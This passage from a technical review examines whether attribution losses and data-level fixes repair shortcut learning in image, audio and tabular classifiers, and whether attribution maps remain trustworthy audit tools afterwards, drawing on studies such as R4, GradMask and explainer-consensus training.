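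Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, avoided blank regions by pasting objects onto other backgrounds. They compared accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class with accuracy on backgrounds from random classes. Both sets contain the same traces of editing, so the gap in accuracy reflects the background. The gap was 13 to 22 points for five networks trained on their nine-class photographs. Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on them by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on ordinary photographs. Networks trained this way scored about 15% when shown only the background, where chance is 11%.

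On the clothing images, the random-shortcut test comes closest to this design, since the garment and the misleading cue appear together. That accuracy gain is therefore the main evidence that Sufficiency changed the behaviour, and the foreground-only and shortcut-only tests support it. Ying and colleagues also had reason to be cautious about such tests. Across their networks, ordinary test accuracy correlated with accuracy on shifted answers at 0.863, and adding three measures of this kind to the prediction lowered the correlation to 0.852.

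### Better maps from the attribution losses

The attribution losses improved plausibility the most, raising the share of the map that falls on the garment by an average of up to 14 percentage points. Sufficiency raised it less, and Uncertainty did not raise it consistently.

For saliency maps, this measure is the share of the map inside the garment, which is one minus the Invariance loss, except that training uses the map for the true class and testing uses the map for the predicted class. A better score on saliency maps therefore shows that training reduced the loss and that the reduction carries over to new images. By itself, it is not evidence that the network relies less on the patch.

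The other five explainers were not used in training. Two of them, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the saliency maps of noisy copies of the image), also compute gradients, and their maps improved in much the same way as the saliency maps. The maps from occlusion, LIME and SHAP (which, like LIME, fits a linear model to randomly masked images, but with weights from game theory) improved less, and not as consistently. Agreement among the three gradient-based explainers would therefore not have given an auditor three independent checks.

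The occlusion, LIME and SHAP maps changed less than the saliency map. All three explain the score of the predicted class, so they would have gone blank along with the saliency map if the network had moved the shortcut to the scores of other classes. Their smaller change suggests that this isn't mainly what happened. A response that is flat at the training images and steep between them would fit better, as would a modest real repair that the gradient-based maps exaggerate. The study guided only saliency, so it can't show whether a loss on occlusion or SHAP would have changed the network's behaviour more.

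Dembinsky and colleagues describe the result as a case of Goodhart's law. Earlier work on chest X-rays had also found that better-placed maps did not guarantee better generalisation. The attribution losses did raise accuracy a little, but choosing among the repaired networks by their maps would have favoured Invariance and Alignment, although Sufficiency was the better repair. In the VisFIS experiments, ranking by plausibility would have picked out Alignment, the most accurate single objective, but placed Sufficiency below no repair at all, even though Sufficiency raised accuracy by 4.1 points.

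### Lower fidelity after the better repair

The most awkward result for data-level fixes concerned fidelity. The researchers measured it with the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS) from *Perturbation Effect*, a paper by Simic, Sabol and Veas on misleading fidelity tests for time series. The test overwrites 5% of the pixels at a time, in one run starting with the highest scores in the map and in another starting with the lowest. M<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the network's original prediction is unchanged after step i of the highest-first run, and 0 if not. L<sub>i</sub> is the same for the lowest-first run.

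$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

The weight w<sub>i</sub> falls from 1 at the first step towards 0, so the early steps count most. For a good score, the answer must change quickly when the top pixels are removed and stay the same for a long time when the bottom ones are removed.

No repair improved DDS reliably. Invariance and Alignment raised it for some gradient-based maps of the ResNet18, but less consistently than they raised plausibility. Sufficiency often lowered it. When the background matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy and made the model rely more on the garment, but DDS fell for all six explainers. The transformer started with lower scores and improved more often, but no objective was consistently best there either.

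The simplest interpretation is that explainers are less accurate on a network after Sufficiency training. If so, attribution maps can become less trustworthy even when the loss doesn't include attributions.

But DDS can also fall when the map is perfect. If a network uses only the corner patch and the map ranks that patch first, the first step of the highest-first run removes the patch and changes the answer, while the lowest-first run leaves the patch until last. With 20 steps, DDS is then about 5.5, its maximum. If a repair makes the network use the garment instead, and the map ranks the garment's pixels correctly, the answer may stay the same through two steps of the highest-first run, because a coat is still recognisable with a sleeve missing. That alone lowers DDS by 1 + 0.95³ ≈ 1.86, about a third, although the map is as accurate as before.

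Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, make the same point about a related measure, the average drop in output as features are removed. They compare two linear models whose true attributions are known, one with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the other with 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Removing features in the correct order gives an average drop of 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second. Both attributions are perfect, but the model with more evenly spread weights scores worse. In experiments with language classifiers, the best achievable score averaged 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another on the same data.

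The last two columns of the VisFIS table support the same conclusion. After Sufficiency training, removing the top objects lowered the network's confidence by 26.5 points instead of 47.6, which counts as worse fidelity. Keeping only the top objects no longer lowered confidence at all, compared with a 34.7-point drop before, which counts as better fidelity. A network that handles missing objects well would show both changes. Training that kept random objects had almost the same effect, so the human masks were not the cause. Researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, likewise warn in a catalogue of such measures that training with random masking may reduce fidelity.

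Dembinsky and colleagues repeated the DDS test on the clothing images with random noise in place of the average colour, and the overall pattern was similar. Sufficiency never trains on such noise, so familiarity with blank regions can't fully explain the pattern. A shift from a small patch to a larger, partly redundant garment could lower the score under either kind of overwriting, and so could a real loss of fidelity.

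The researchers prefer a third explanation for the ResNet18 trained with all four objectives on the strongest patch shortcut, where accuracy, reliance and plausibility all improved but DDS fell. They suggest that training shifted the map towards the garment more than it shifted the network, so the map understates the patch's remaining influence. This is plausible because the combination includes two attribution losses, but it can't explain the falls in DDS under Sufficiency alone, where no loss acted on the map.

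Edin and colleagues' correction could help separate these explanations. For a given network and input, they find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the features could get, and report where the map's score falls between them. Both linear models then get the maximum score. Trying every ordering is infeasible for thousands of pixels, but they also give a faster approximate search, which might be practical for the 32 or so segments that LIME and SHAP use. If the corrected score still fell after Sufficiency training, the maps themselves would have become less accurate.

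## Whether attribution maps are reliable enough to be worth protecting

Keeping attributions out of the loss is meant to keep attribution maps useful to auditors. If maps were a poor guide to shortcuts even before anyone trained on them, there would be little to protect, and a developer might as well choose whichever repair works best. A map can mislead by marking a shortcut the network doesn't use (a false alarm) or by failing to show one it does use (a miss). Experiments have found both errors in networks trained without attribution losses.

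### Chest X-rays where maps and accuracy disagree

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption that a network that generalises well has attribution maps that fall on the features a doctor would use. They used three tasks in which the shortcut goes with one label in training and the opposite label in testing, and trained networks in six ways, with ten random seeds for each.

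One method trains on labels alone. Another, a data-level fix, shuffles all the pixels outside a human mask during training but leaves the test images intact. Two methods make the network's internal activations similar for the masked and intact versions of an image. Activation matching penalises the distance between them, while adversarial matching trains a second network to tell them apart and trains the first to prevent this. Neither computes an attribution map. The last two methods, the right-for-the-right-reasons penalty of Ross and colleagues and GradMask, are attribution losses. GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the two class logits and penalises it outside the mask.

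In the synthetic task, the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In training, a small box appeared in one bottom corner when there was one cross and in the other when there were two. The test images switched the corners. The network trained on labels alone used the box and got essentially every test image wrong. All five repairs prevented this, although training with the two attribution losses was unstable. Across the seeds, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses tended to do better in testing. But the network trained on masked images did well even though its map still marked the box.

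The other two tasks used real chest X-rays. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and the shortcut was which of two hospital collections the image came from. The mask was a circle that cut off the edges of the image. In the other, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had entered the patient from the front or the back. The masks were boxes around the affected parts of the lungs. In both tasks, the link between shortcut and disease held for 90% of the sick patients in training and reversed in testing.

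The table gives AUC, the chance that the network scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the input-gradient map, divided by the total area they cover. The map marks as many pixels as the mask contains, so an overlap of 0.40 means about 57% of the marked pixels lie inside the mask.

| Training | AUC, site | Overlap, site | AUC, view | Overlap, view |
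| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels alone | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial matching | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right-for-the-right-reasons penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the site task, masked training gave the best AUC, but an auditor comparing its overlap with the untreated network's would have seen no improvement. Other explainers gave mixed results, with overlap rising from 0.33 to 0.38 for integrated gradients and falling from 0.41 to 0.38 for occlusion. On the view task, GradMask had the best overlap but an AUC no better than guessing, while activation matching had the best AUC but less overlap than the untreated network. When Viviano and colleagues plotted every seed, the positive relationship from the synthetic task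 was absent from both X-ray tasks. They came to doubt whether maps could show that a network had overfitted.

GradMask trains on the attribution map, so its result is weak evidence against maps in general. Goodhart's law would lead us to expect a good map on a poor network when the map is part of the loss, and the result supports leaving it out. Evidence that maps were weak from the start has to come from methods that never computed one during training.

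The masked training result on the view task is also hard to interpret. An AUC of 0.20 means that the shortcut was misleading the network, and a network that had learned nothing would have scored about 0.50. When Viviano and colleagues removed the link between view and disease, masked training scored 0.50, compared with 0.76 for labels alone. Its 0.56 with the link may therefore come from a network that had learned very little about pneumonia. Activation matching is better evidence, because it scored 0.60 even without the link.

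Overlap with a mask also measures how plausible a map looks, not how faithfully it reflects what the network used. Viviano and colleagues add that their samples were small, that the shifts between training and testing were large, and that they studied only medical images apart from the synthetic task. Their results are enough to rule out ranking repaired networks by how sensible their maps look, but they don't show that the maps were wrong about what the networks used.

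### A false alarm or a real response

On the site task, the map for the network trained on masked images marked the patients' shoulders even more than the untreated network's map did. This may be a false alarm, with the explainer marking shoulders that the network no longer uses. Or the network may really respond to shoulders, since training shuffled the pixels outside the circle and the loss therefore never penalised a response to an intact shoulder. The tanh model has the same gap in training when it is trained only on grey squares.

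Viviano and colleagues lean towards reading the attribution outside the mask as a real response by the network. They suggest that a convolutional network learns filters from what is inside the mask, and that these filters also react to similar shapes outside it. The AUC of 0.77 fits this reading, because it is far below the 0.93 that the same architecture reached when site and disease were unrelated, so something was still misleading the network. That may not have been the shoulders, though, since images from two hospitals may also differ in contrast or sharpness, which a circular mask doesn't remove.

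A network can also respond to a feature without using it as a shortcut. Suppose a network counts crosses by adding up edges, and the box adds the same amount c to its score in either corner. Occlusion would correctly attribute c to the box. But every test image contains a box, so every score rises by c and the ranking of the images stays the same. The map is faithful, but an auditor who took it as proof of a shortcut would be wrong. A map of a single image can show that the box affects the score, but not whether the box's position does. The auditor could find that out by moving the box to the other corner and checking whether the answer changes.

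*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a similar case in sound. Its researchers added coughs to the training recordings of a speech emotion classifier so that it came to rely on them. The explainer, which silences parts of a recording and measures how the output changes, located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. For a classifier trained on the original recordings, the map of one clip mainly marked the word "great", but it also gave some weight to an added cough. The paper treats this as real sensitivity to the cough, since the classifier had probably heard very few coughs. That is plausible, because the explainer scores sounds by the effect of removing them.

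After a data-level fix, a map that still marks the shortcut is a reason to run another test. Covering the shortcut is more likely to produce an ambiguous map than randomising it, because randomising trains the network on the values it will meet later.

### Looking for a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

Finding a known shortcut on a map is much easier than noticing an unknown one. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the harder problem with an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

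They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and name dog breeds. In each data set, they planted a shortcut in one class, either a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network used the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how many moved to the shortcut's class. They classed a network as a shortcut network if more than 85% of the images moved, and as sound if fewer than 10% moved for every class and every planted shortcut.

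They then compared maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table shows their results for input gradients.

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
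| Sound network's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| The two networks' maps of untagged images, with each other | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Blur network's map of a blurred image, with a map of the blurred area alone | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The first two rows show false alarms, since both networks' maps resembled a map of the tag, and on dogs the sound network's map resembled it more than the other network's did. The last row shows a miss, since the maps hardly marked the blurred area even when the network depended on it. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave similar results. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, matched the tag best (0.81 on hands) but also had a high false-alarm score (0.61).

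Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the third row that maps of untagged images don't reveal the tag. But on their own scale a similarity of 0.37 is weak, so the two networks' maps did differ. An auditor would have trouble using that difference, since they have no sound network to compare with and nothing in an untagged image points to a tag. Many real audits are also easier than this comparison. If the audit images come from the same source as the training images, every hand in the tagged class carries the tag, and an auditor who maps a few images from each class will see it.

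They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use. Some had heard about possible shortcuts and others had not. When people saw no explanation of the network's predictions, the median rating for shortcut networks was 4 in both groups. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3 in both groups, compared with 4 for sound networks. The maps made people a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The only median below 3 was a 2, from people who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores. TCAV measures a network's sensitivity to concepts the auditor supplies, so it can test for a tag only if the auditor has thought of tags.

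### What a classifier can find in the maps

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) argues that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. It compares an ideal explainer, which marks exactly what a network uses, with a random one, which produces noise. On the measure of whether a map marks a known shortcut, the ideal explainer scored 1.000 and the random one 0.965. Their false-alarm scores were also close, at 0.990 and 0.996. If noise scores nearly the same as a perfect map, the similarity scores in the last table are weak evidence of how good the maps are. This problem doesn't affect the ratings that people gave.

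Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a classifier. They trained 100 networks that used a planted shortcut and 100 that didn't, computed integrated-gradients maps, and trained the classifier to tell which kind of network a map came from. They then tested it on maps from networks it had not trained on, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on simple two-dimensional shapes, depending on the shortcut, and 99% to 100% of the time on pictures of three-dimensional shapes.

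Maps therefore hold more information about shortcuts than people get out of them. However, the classifier's scores were also near-perfect for images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to unrelated classes. An ideal map of such an image is the same for both kinds of network, and in Cardozo and colleagues' test with ideal maps, the classifier could only guess on these images. It must have used side effects of the training, which they say a person would not notice. An auditor can't easily copy the method, because training the classifier requires many networks that are known to use the shortcut, so the auditor would have to know the shortcut already.

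### Maps of training images and lists of sounds

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) tries to make unknown shortcuts easier to notice by computing maps of training images instead of test images. Bacha and George put a red square on the training photographs of sheep but not on those of cows. The network then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. A Grad-CAM map of one such mistake highlighted the sheep but could not reveal the square, because the test image didn't contain one.

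Their method first measures how similarly a training image z and a test image z′ would change the network's weights θ:

$$S(z, z') = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z),\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z')\big)$$

where 𝓛 is the loss on one image. It then takes the gradient of S with respect to the pixels of the training image. For the mistaken sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with squares, and the map marked the square. As Bacha and George put squares on a larger share of the sheep, the network did worse on sheep without them and the maps gave the squares more weight.

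To check the maps on ordinary photographs, they kept only the highest-scoring 20% of the pixels in a training image and trained the network on it for one more step. The loss on the matching test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The advantage over random pixels was no longer statistically significant when they kept 70%.

The comparison with Grad-CAM is weaker evidence against ordinary maps than it seems, since a Grad-CAM map of a training image of a sheep might well have marked the square too. The method is useful because it lets an auditor trace a mistake to the training images behind it, but it requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. The map is also still an input gradient, so it would be nearly blank if the response were flat at the training images, as in the tanh example with k = 5.

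Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, turn maps into lists of named sounds. They trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. An explainer selected the tenth of each clip that mattered most to the classifier, and six audio-language models described that part. A language model extracted the sounds that recurred for each class, and the list included only those found in descriptions from at least three of the six models.

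Bolaños and colleagues tested which classifiers had learned a shortcut by comparing recall on clips with and without the extra sound. Recall fell significantly for four of the five classifiers, most for the one trained on liquids with female speech (from 0.847 to 0.579). Three of the four shortcuts appeared by name in the lists: laughter, male speech and "speaking". Wind appeared only as "continuous sound", which an auditor would have to listen to before understanding it. The fifth classifier, trained on dogs with ticking clocks, had not learned to depend on the clocks, and no clock appeared in its list, which is encouraging but only one case.

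The lists also contained mistakes, such as "explosion" for dense applause and "sneezing" for a small dog. "Crowd noise" and "beep" appeared for a classifier with no planted shortcut. Bolaños and colleagues traced both to sounds in the clips and count them as unexpected discoveries. They report no test of whether removing the crowd noise would change the predictions, so these may be shortcuts or false alarms.

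### Tests that need no map

An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it without an attribution map. The simplest way is to compare accuracy across groups, such as waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land. This measures the harm directly, but it requires a label for the suspected feature on every test image and enough images in the rare groups. With 56 waterbirds on land, as in the Waterbirds training set, and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points. The number of groups also doubles with each suspected feature that can be present or absent, so five such features make 64 groups in a two-class task.

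Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested repairs with little data and very small minority groups. They found that labelling groups by hand is often infeasible, and that having too few minority examples in the validation data made the choice between models or settings unreliable. They also tried to get the group labels from attribution maps using SpRAy, a method that clusters the maps of many images. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size.

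A difference in accuracy between groups may also come from one group being easier. Counterfactual edits avoid this problem because they change only the suspected feature. Adebayo and colleagues used such a test to sort their networks, and pasting patches beside cancers in the skin-lesion photographs is another example. The test takes two predictions per image, but making the edit without introducing artifacts can be difficult. It is easy for a text tag and hard for a background or a writing style.

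Auditors can use tests on existing data to decide which edits are worth making. The text-classifier audit in *UNMASK* (2026) first looks at real examples where a suspected cue is present but the label disagrees with it. The cue goes on to counterfactual testing only if the classifier gives the cue's usual label significantly more often on these examples than it does when the cue is absent. A cue that almost never disagrees with the label will leave too few examples for this comparison.

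Shortcut-only inputs are easier to make than realistic edits. But as the clothing images showed, a network can recognise the shortcut when it appears alone and still ignore it when the garment is visible.

### What a map adds to these tests

All of these tests check for shortcuts the auditor already suspects, so a network can pass every one while relying on a different shortcut. An attribution map can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, as it did with the dark corners in the skin-lesion photographs. Accuracy by group can't do this, and even when it reveals a problem, it doesn't show where in the image the cause lies. The method in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* can help locate the cause by sorting images according to where their maps place the shortcut. Some of the resulting groups contain a large share of the model's errors. But the method needs a known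 attribute and a reference model trained on balanced data, so it refines an existing suspicion.

If an auditor uses maps only to list possible shortcuts, false alarms do little harm. When a map marks a hospital tag that the network doesn't rely on, one edit test will show that. Misses do more harm, because the auditor won't test for a shortcut they don't suspect. An attribution loss makes misses more likely wherever it acts on the map.

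How much an auditor would lose depends on the type of shortcut. Maps can show a tag, a patch or a plaster, at least when the auditor looks at images that contain one. They are much worse at showing a blurred background, and may be no better at showing differences in contrast between two hospitals. Most untreated networks may already have clean maps for shortcuts like these, and the earlier calculation showed that training on the map then destroys little evidence. But an attribution loss is also of little use against them, because it needs a mask around the shortcut and an explainer that responds to it. If input gradients barely register a blurred background, penalising them will do little to stop a network from using it.

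## Using attributions in training while keeping a check

Some shortcuts have no good data-level fix. If a ruler covers part of a skin lesion, a counterexample would have to show the skin underneath, and nobody knows what it looked like. If every waterbird in the training set is over water, there are no exceptions to reweight. An attribution loss needs only the location of the ruler or the bird. A developer in this position may well want to use one, so it matters how hard the loss is to evade and how much of the audit still works after training with it.

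### Cheap masks

In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and colleagues tested an attribution loss on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird during training. They drew on boxes around the birds in 1% of the training images and rewarded the network for keeping its positive attributions inside the box. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%. That is a real change in behaviour for very little annotation, but 56% isn't far above chance with two classes.

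On everyday photographs, training with boxes on 25 images raised the share of attribution inside the box by up to 23 percentage points and lowered F1 by only 0.3. This is weaker evidence that a few masks are enough, because the loss directly optimised that share.

The masks can also be rough, depending on what they mark. Rao and colleagues enlarged their boxes by up to 50% with almost no effect on this loss. Ghitu and colleagues, whose masks mark the shortcut instead of the object, found that enlarging them did more harm than any other error they tried, because the larger masks also suppressed legitimate features.

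### Penalising gradients around each image

An ordinary gradient penalty acts only at the training images, so a response that is flat there and steep elsewhere can satisfy it. Ghitu and colleagues search for the steepest point nearby and penalise the gradient there. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons":

$$L = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\big\|$$

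The mask m is 1 on the pixels a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and ξ is a change of size less than ε. Suppose the gradient in the marked region is no larger than δ anywhere within that radius. Changing the marked pixels then changes the output by

$$\big|f(x+m\odot\xi) - f(x)\big| = \left|\int_0^1 \big(m\odot\nabla f(x+t\,m\odot\xi)\big)\cdot\xi\,dt\,\right| \le \delta\epsilon$$

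A small penalty therefore guarantees a small finite change, while a small gradient at the image alone does not. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound, δε(1 + ε/2), from a Taylor expansion. In one step, they treat a bound on the gradient as a bound on the curvature, which doesn't hold in general, but the integral gives the result without that step.

The tanh example shows how large ε has to be. The table gives the steepest slope within a radius ε of a red square, where a is how much the network relies on the colour and k is how abruptly its response changes between red and blue.

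| Search radius ε | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary penalty) | 0.55a | 0.0009a | 0.00000008a |
| 0.5 | 1.0a | 0.13a | 0.002a |
| 1 | 1.3a | 5.0a | 10a |

At a radius of 1, the searches from red and from blue together cover every colour in between. The response has to rise by 2a over that distance, so the two maxima average at least a, whatever the shape of the curve. Raising k now increases the penalty. At a radius of 0.5, raising k can still avoid the penalty, so the developer has to know the range of values the shortcut takes to choose the radius, just as with a data edit.

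Finding the true maximum is intractable for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. Rand-R4 samples random changes and keeps the worst, while Adv-R4 searches for the worst one using gradient steps. Both can miss a region where the network's output changes steeply. Cert-R4 passes ranges of pixel values forwards and backwards through the network to get an upper bound, which may be much too high but is never too low.

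As written, all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training image, not how large it is. A straight-line response, g(s) = as, would score zero for any a. The guarantee therefore also needs the ordinary penalty at the training image.

The table shows accuracy on the worst group of test images. In the leaf task, the network has to detect disease, and the shortcut is the background.

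| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy skin images | Skin lesions | Leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels alone | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Gradient penalty and certified perturbations | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

These scores measure behaviour, so they are good evidence that a robust attribution loss repairs models better than an ordinary one. No variant was best everywhere, and some results varied widely between runs (Rand-R4 on leaves had a standard deviation of 29 points). Adv-R4 scales to networks as large as ResNet-18, but Cert-R4 doesn't. On film reviews with planted decoys, Adv-R4 raised worst-group accuracy to 83.0%, compared with 64.7% for the ordinary penalty. The comparison doesn't include maps from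 held-out explainers, so it doesn't show what an auditor would still see in them.

The upper bound can still serve as a check after it has been used in training because, unlike a clean map, a small certified bound on the gradient's size implies low reliance within the radius. In practice the bounds are loose. On the decoy digits, Cert-R4 cut the average width of the certified range for each masked pixel's gradient from about 500 to 0.93. A width near 1 allows a large change in the output when many pixels change together, so it falls well short of proving that the network ignores the squares.

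### Penalising the worst prediction

Heo and colleagues apply the same kind of search to the prediction instead of the gradient:

$$L = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + m\odot\epsilon),\, y\big)$$

This loss contains no attribution map, so it counts as a data-level fix, although the edits depend on the network's current weights. For a Gaussian process, Heo and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the output can change with the nuisance feature. Covering more of that feature's range in training lowers the limit without making the whole function smoother.

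Ghitu and colleagues argue that this approach controls only part of the change in the output and misses higher-order terms. This argument is hard to accept in general, because a bound on the worst prediction already includes terms of every order. Cert-R4's better results may have more to do with its objective being easier to optimise.

Heo and colleagues found that the two kinds of loss can complement each other. On digits where the decoy filled half the image, average accuracy was 72.5% with a gradient penalty, 67.6% with perturbations found by gradient search and 96.9% with both. To see why, they measured the input gradients of the penalised network and of one trained with certified perturbations. The median size of the gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 for the penalised network and 6.7 for the other. But the penalty had also shrunk the gradient on the legitimate features, so relative to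 the rest of the image, the decoy gradient was 0.26 for the penalised network and only 0.05 for the other. An auditor would have favoured the penalised network by a factor of about 3,000 when comparing absolute sizes but the other network when comparing ratios, although their accuracies were only about four points apart.

On real images, the attribution term added less. With gradient-search perturbations alone, worst-group accuracy was 78.5% on leaves and 64.4% on skin lesions. Adding the gradient penalty lowered the leaf figure to 76.7% and raised the lesion figure to 67.5%. On the lesions, the penalty alone raised accuracy on benign images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1% but seriously reduced accuracy on cancers, from 79.6% to 63.2%. Perturbations alone gave 65.4% on those benign images and 71.7% on cancers. A developer who has masks but no realistic counterexamples should therefore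 try perturbing the marked region before adding an attribution term to the loss.

### Training explainers to agree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered explanation methods that disagreed in their daily work. In response, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) propose a loss in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* that rewards agreement between a prediction's input-gradient and integrated-gradients maps. The loss needs no human mask, and it measures agreement by combining the correlation between the maps' scores with the correlation between their ranks.

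The experiments used small networks trained on three tabular datasets. On housing data, the two explainers included in the loss agreed on the order of 96% of feature pairs, up from 87%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

This loss should make flat spots harder to exploit. In the tanh example, the two explainers give the red square similar scores only when k is small and the response is nearly straight. Schwarzschild and colleagues found straighter responses after consensus training. Strong weight decay also straightened the responses but barely raised agreement, so straightness alone doesn't explain why consensus training raised it.

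To test whether the loss had corrupted the explanations, Schwarzschild and colleagues also added random features that predict nothing. On electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these among the top five features for 11.8% of the ordinary network's predictions and 9.1% after consensus training. A random ranking would have done so for more than 98%. They conclude that the loss had not corrupted the explanations.

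But this test covers only false alarms. A random feature doesn't help a network predict, so the explainers have no reliance to miss. A test for misses would plant a shortcut, confirm that the network still uses it after consensus training, and check whether LIME still ranks it highly. Until someone runs such a test, agreement between explainers is weaker evidence in a consensus-trained network than in an ordinary one. This also applies to explainers that were not part of the loss, since their agreement rose too.

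### Guiding with one explainer and auditing with another

A developer who uses one explainer in the training loss can audit with another, and researchers have proposed the same split for tools that interpret language models. The split helps to the extent that the two explainers miss different shortcuts. The relevant measure is how often the held-out explainer misses a shortcut in networks where training has already removed that shortcut from the first explainer's map.

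In the earlier invented example, 15% of repaired networks kept the shortcut. When the explainer missed 20% of those networks, a clean map lowered the chance that a network still had the shortcut to 4%. If a held-out explainer misses 60% of them because the same flat spots affect both explainers, a clean map lowers the chance only from 15% to 11%.

Integrated gradients are a weak check on a gradient penalty because they add up the quantity that the penalty shrinks. In some networks they are no check at all. Hesse and colleagues' fast attribution method uses ReLU networks without bias terms, in which multiplying the image by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The gradient is then the same all along the path from a black image to x, so the integral reduces to

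$$\text{IG}_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Rao and colleagues use such networks because they can compute the map in one backward pass. But if a penalty reduces this gradient to zero in the corner, the integrated gradients there are zero too.

In ordinary networks, integrated gradients can reveal a flat spot only if the path from the baseline crosses the steep part. With a red baseline, for example, a red square would score zero.

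Checking attributions at a different layer isn't very independent of the training either. Rao and colleagues found that guiding attributions at a middle layer improved the attribution maps at the input about as much as guiding them there directly.

Friedrich and colleagues recommend putting several explainers in the loss because this improves more of the maps. On decoy digits, penalising both input gradients and Grad-CAM lowered the Grad-CAM wrong-reason score to 3.1, from 13.3 with the gradient penalty alone. Accuracy with random squares was 98.1% with both penalties and 98.8% with the gradient penalty alone. The second penalty therefore did not improve the network, and it meant that Grad-CAM could no longer serve as an independent check. An explainer should go into the loss only if including it changes the network's behaviour, as seems to have happened with rollout in the sentiment classifiers.

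Occlusion is a better check on a model trained with a gradient penalty because it compares the outputs for inputs that are some distance apart. In the tanh example, replacing the red square with grey changes the logit by *a* for every *k*. Occlusion can still miss the shortcut if it explains only one logit, or if the network has learned to treat grey like red. Changing red to blue and checking the predicted label avoids both problems because it measures reliance directly. If training used the same kind of edit, the auditor should edit the images differently, in case the network responds to traces of the editing.

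### Choosing a model by its map

Maps can influence the final model even when they are not in the loss. Developers who try several penalty strengths, checkpoints or edited data sets may be inclined to keep the one with the best-looking map. Rao and colleagues trained each configuration at three penalty strengths and compared every checkpoint on F1 and two map scores. They kept a checkpoint unless another was at least as good on all three measures and better on one. This is a sensible way to show a trade-off, but a developer who released one of those checkpoints would have selected it partly by its map.

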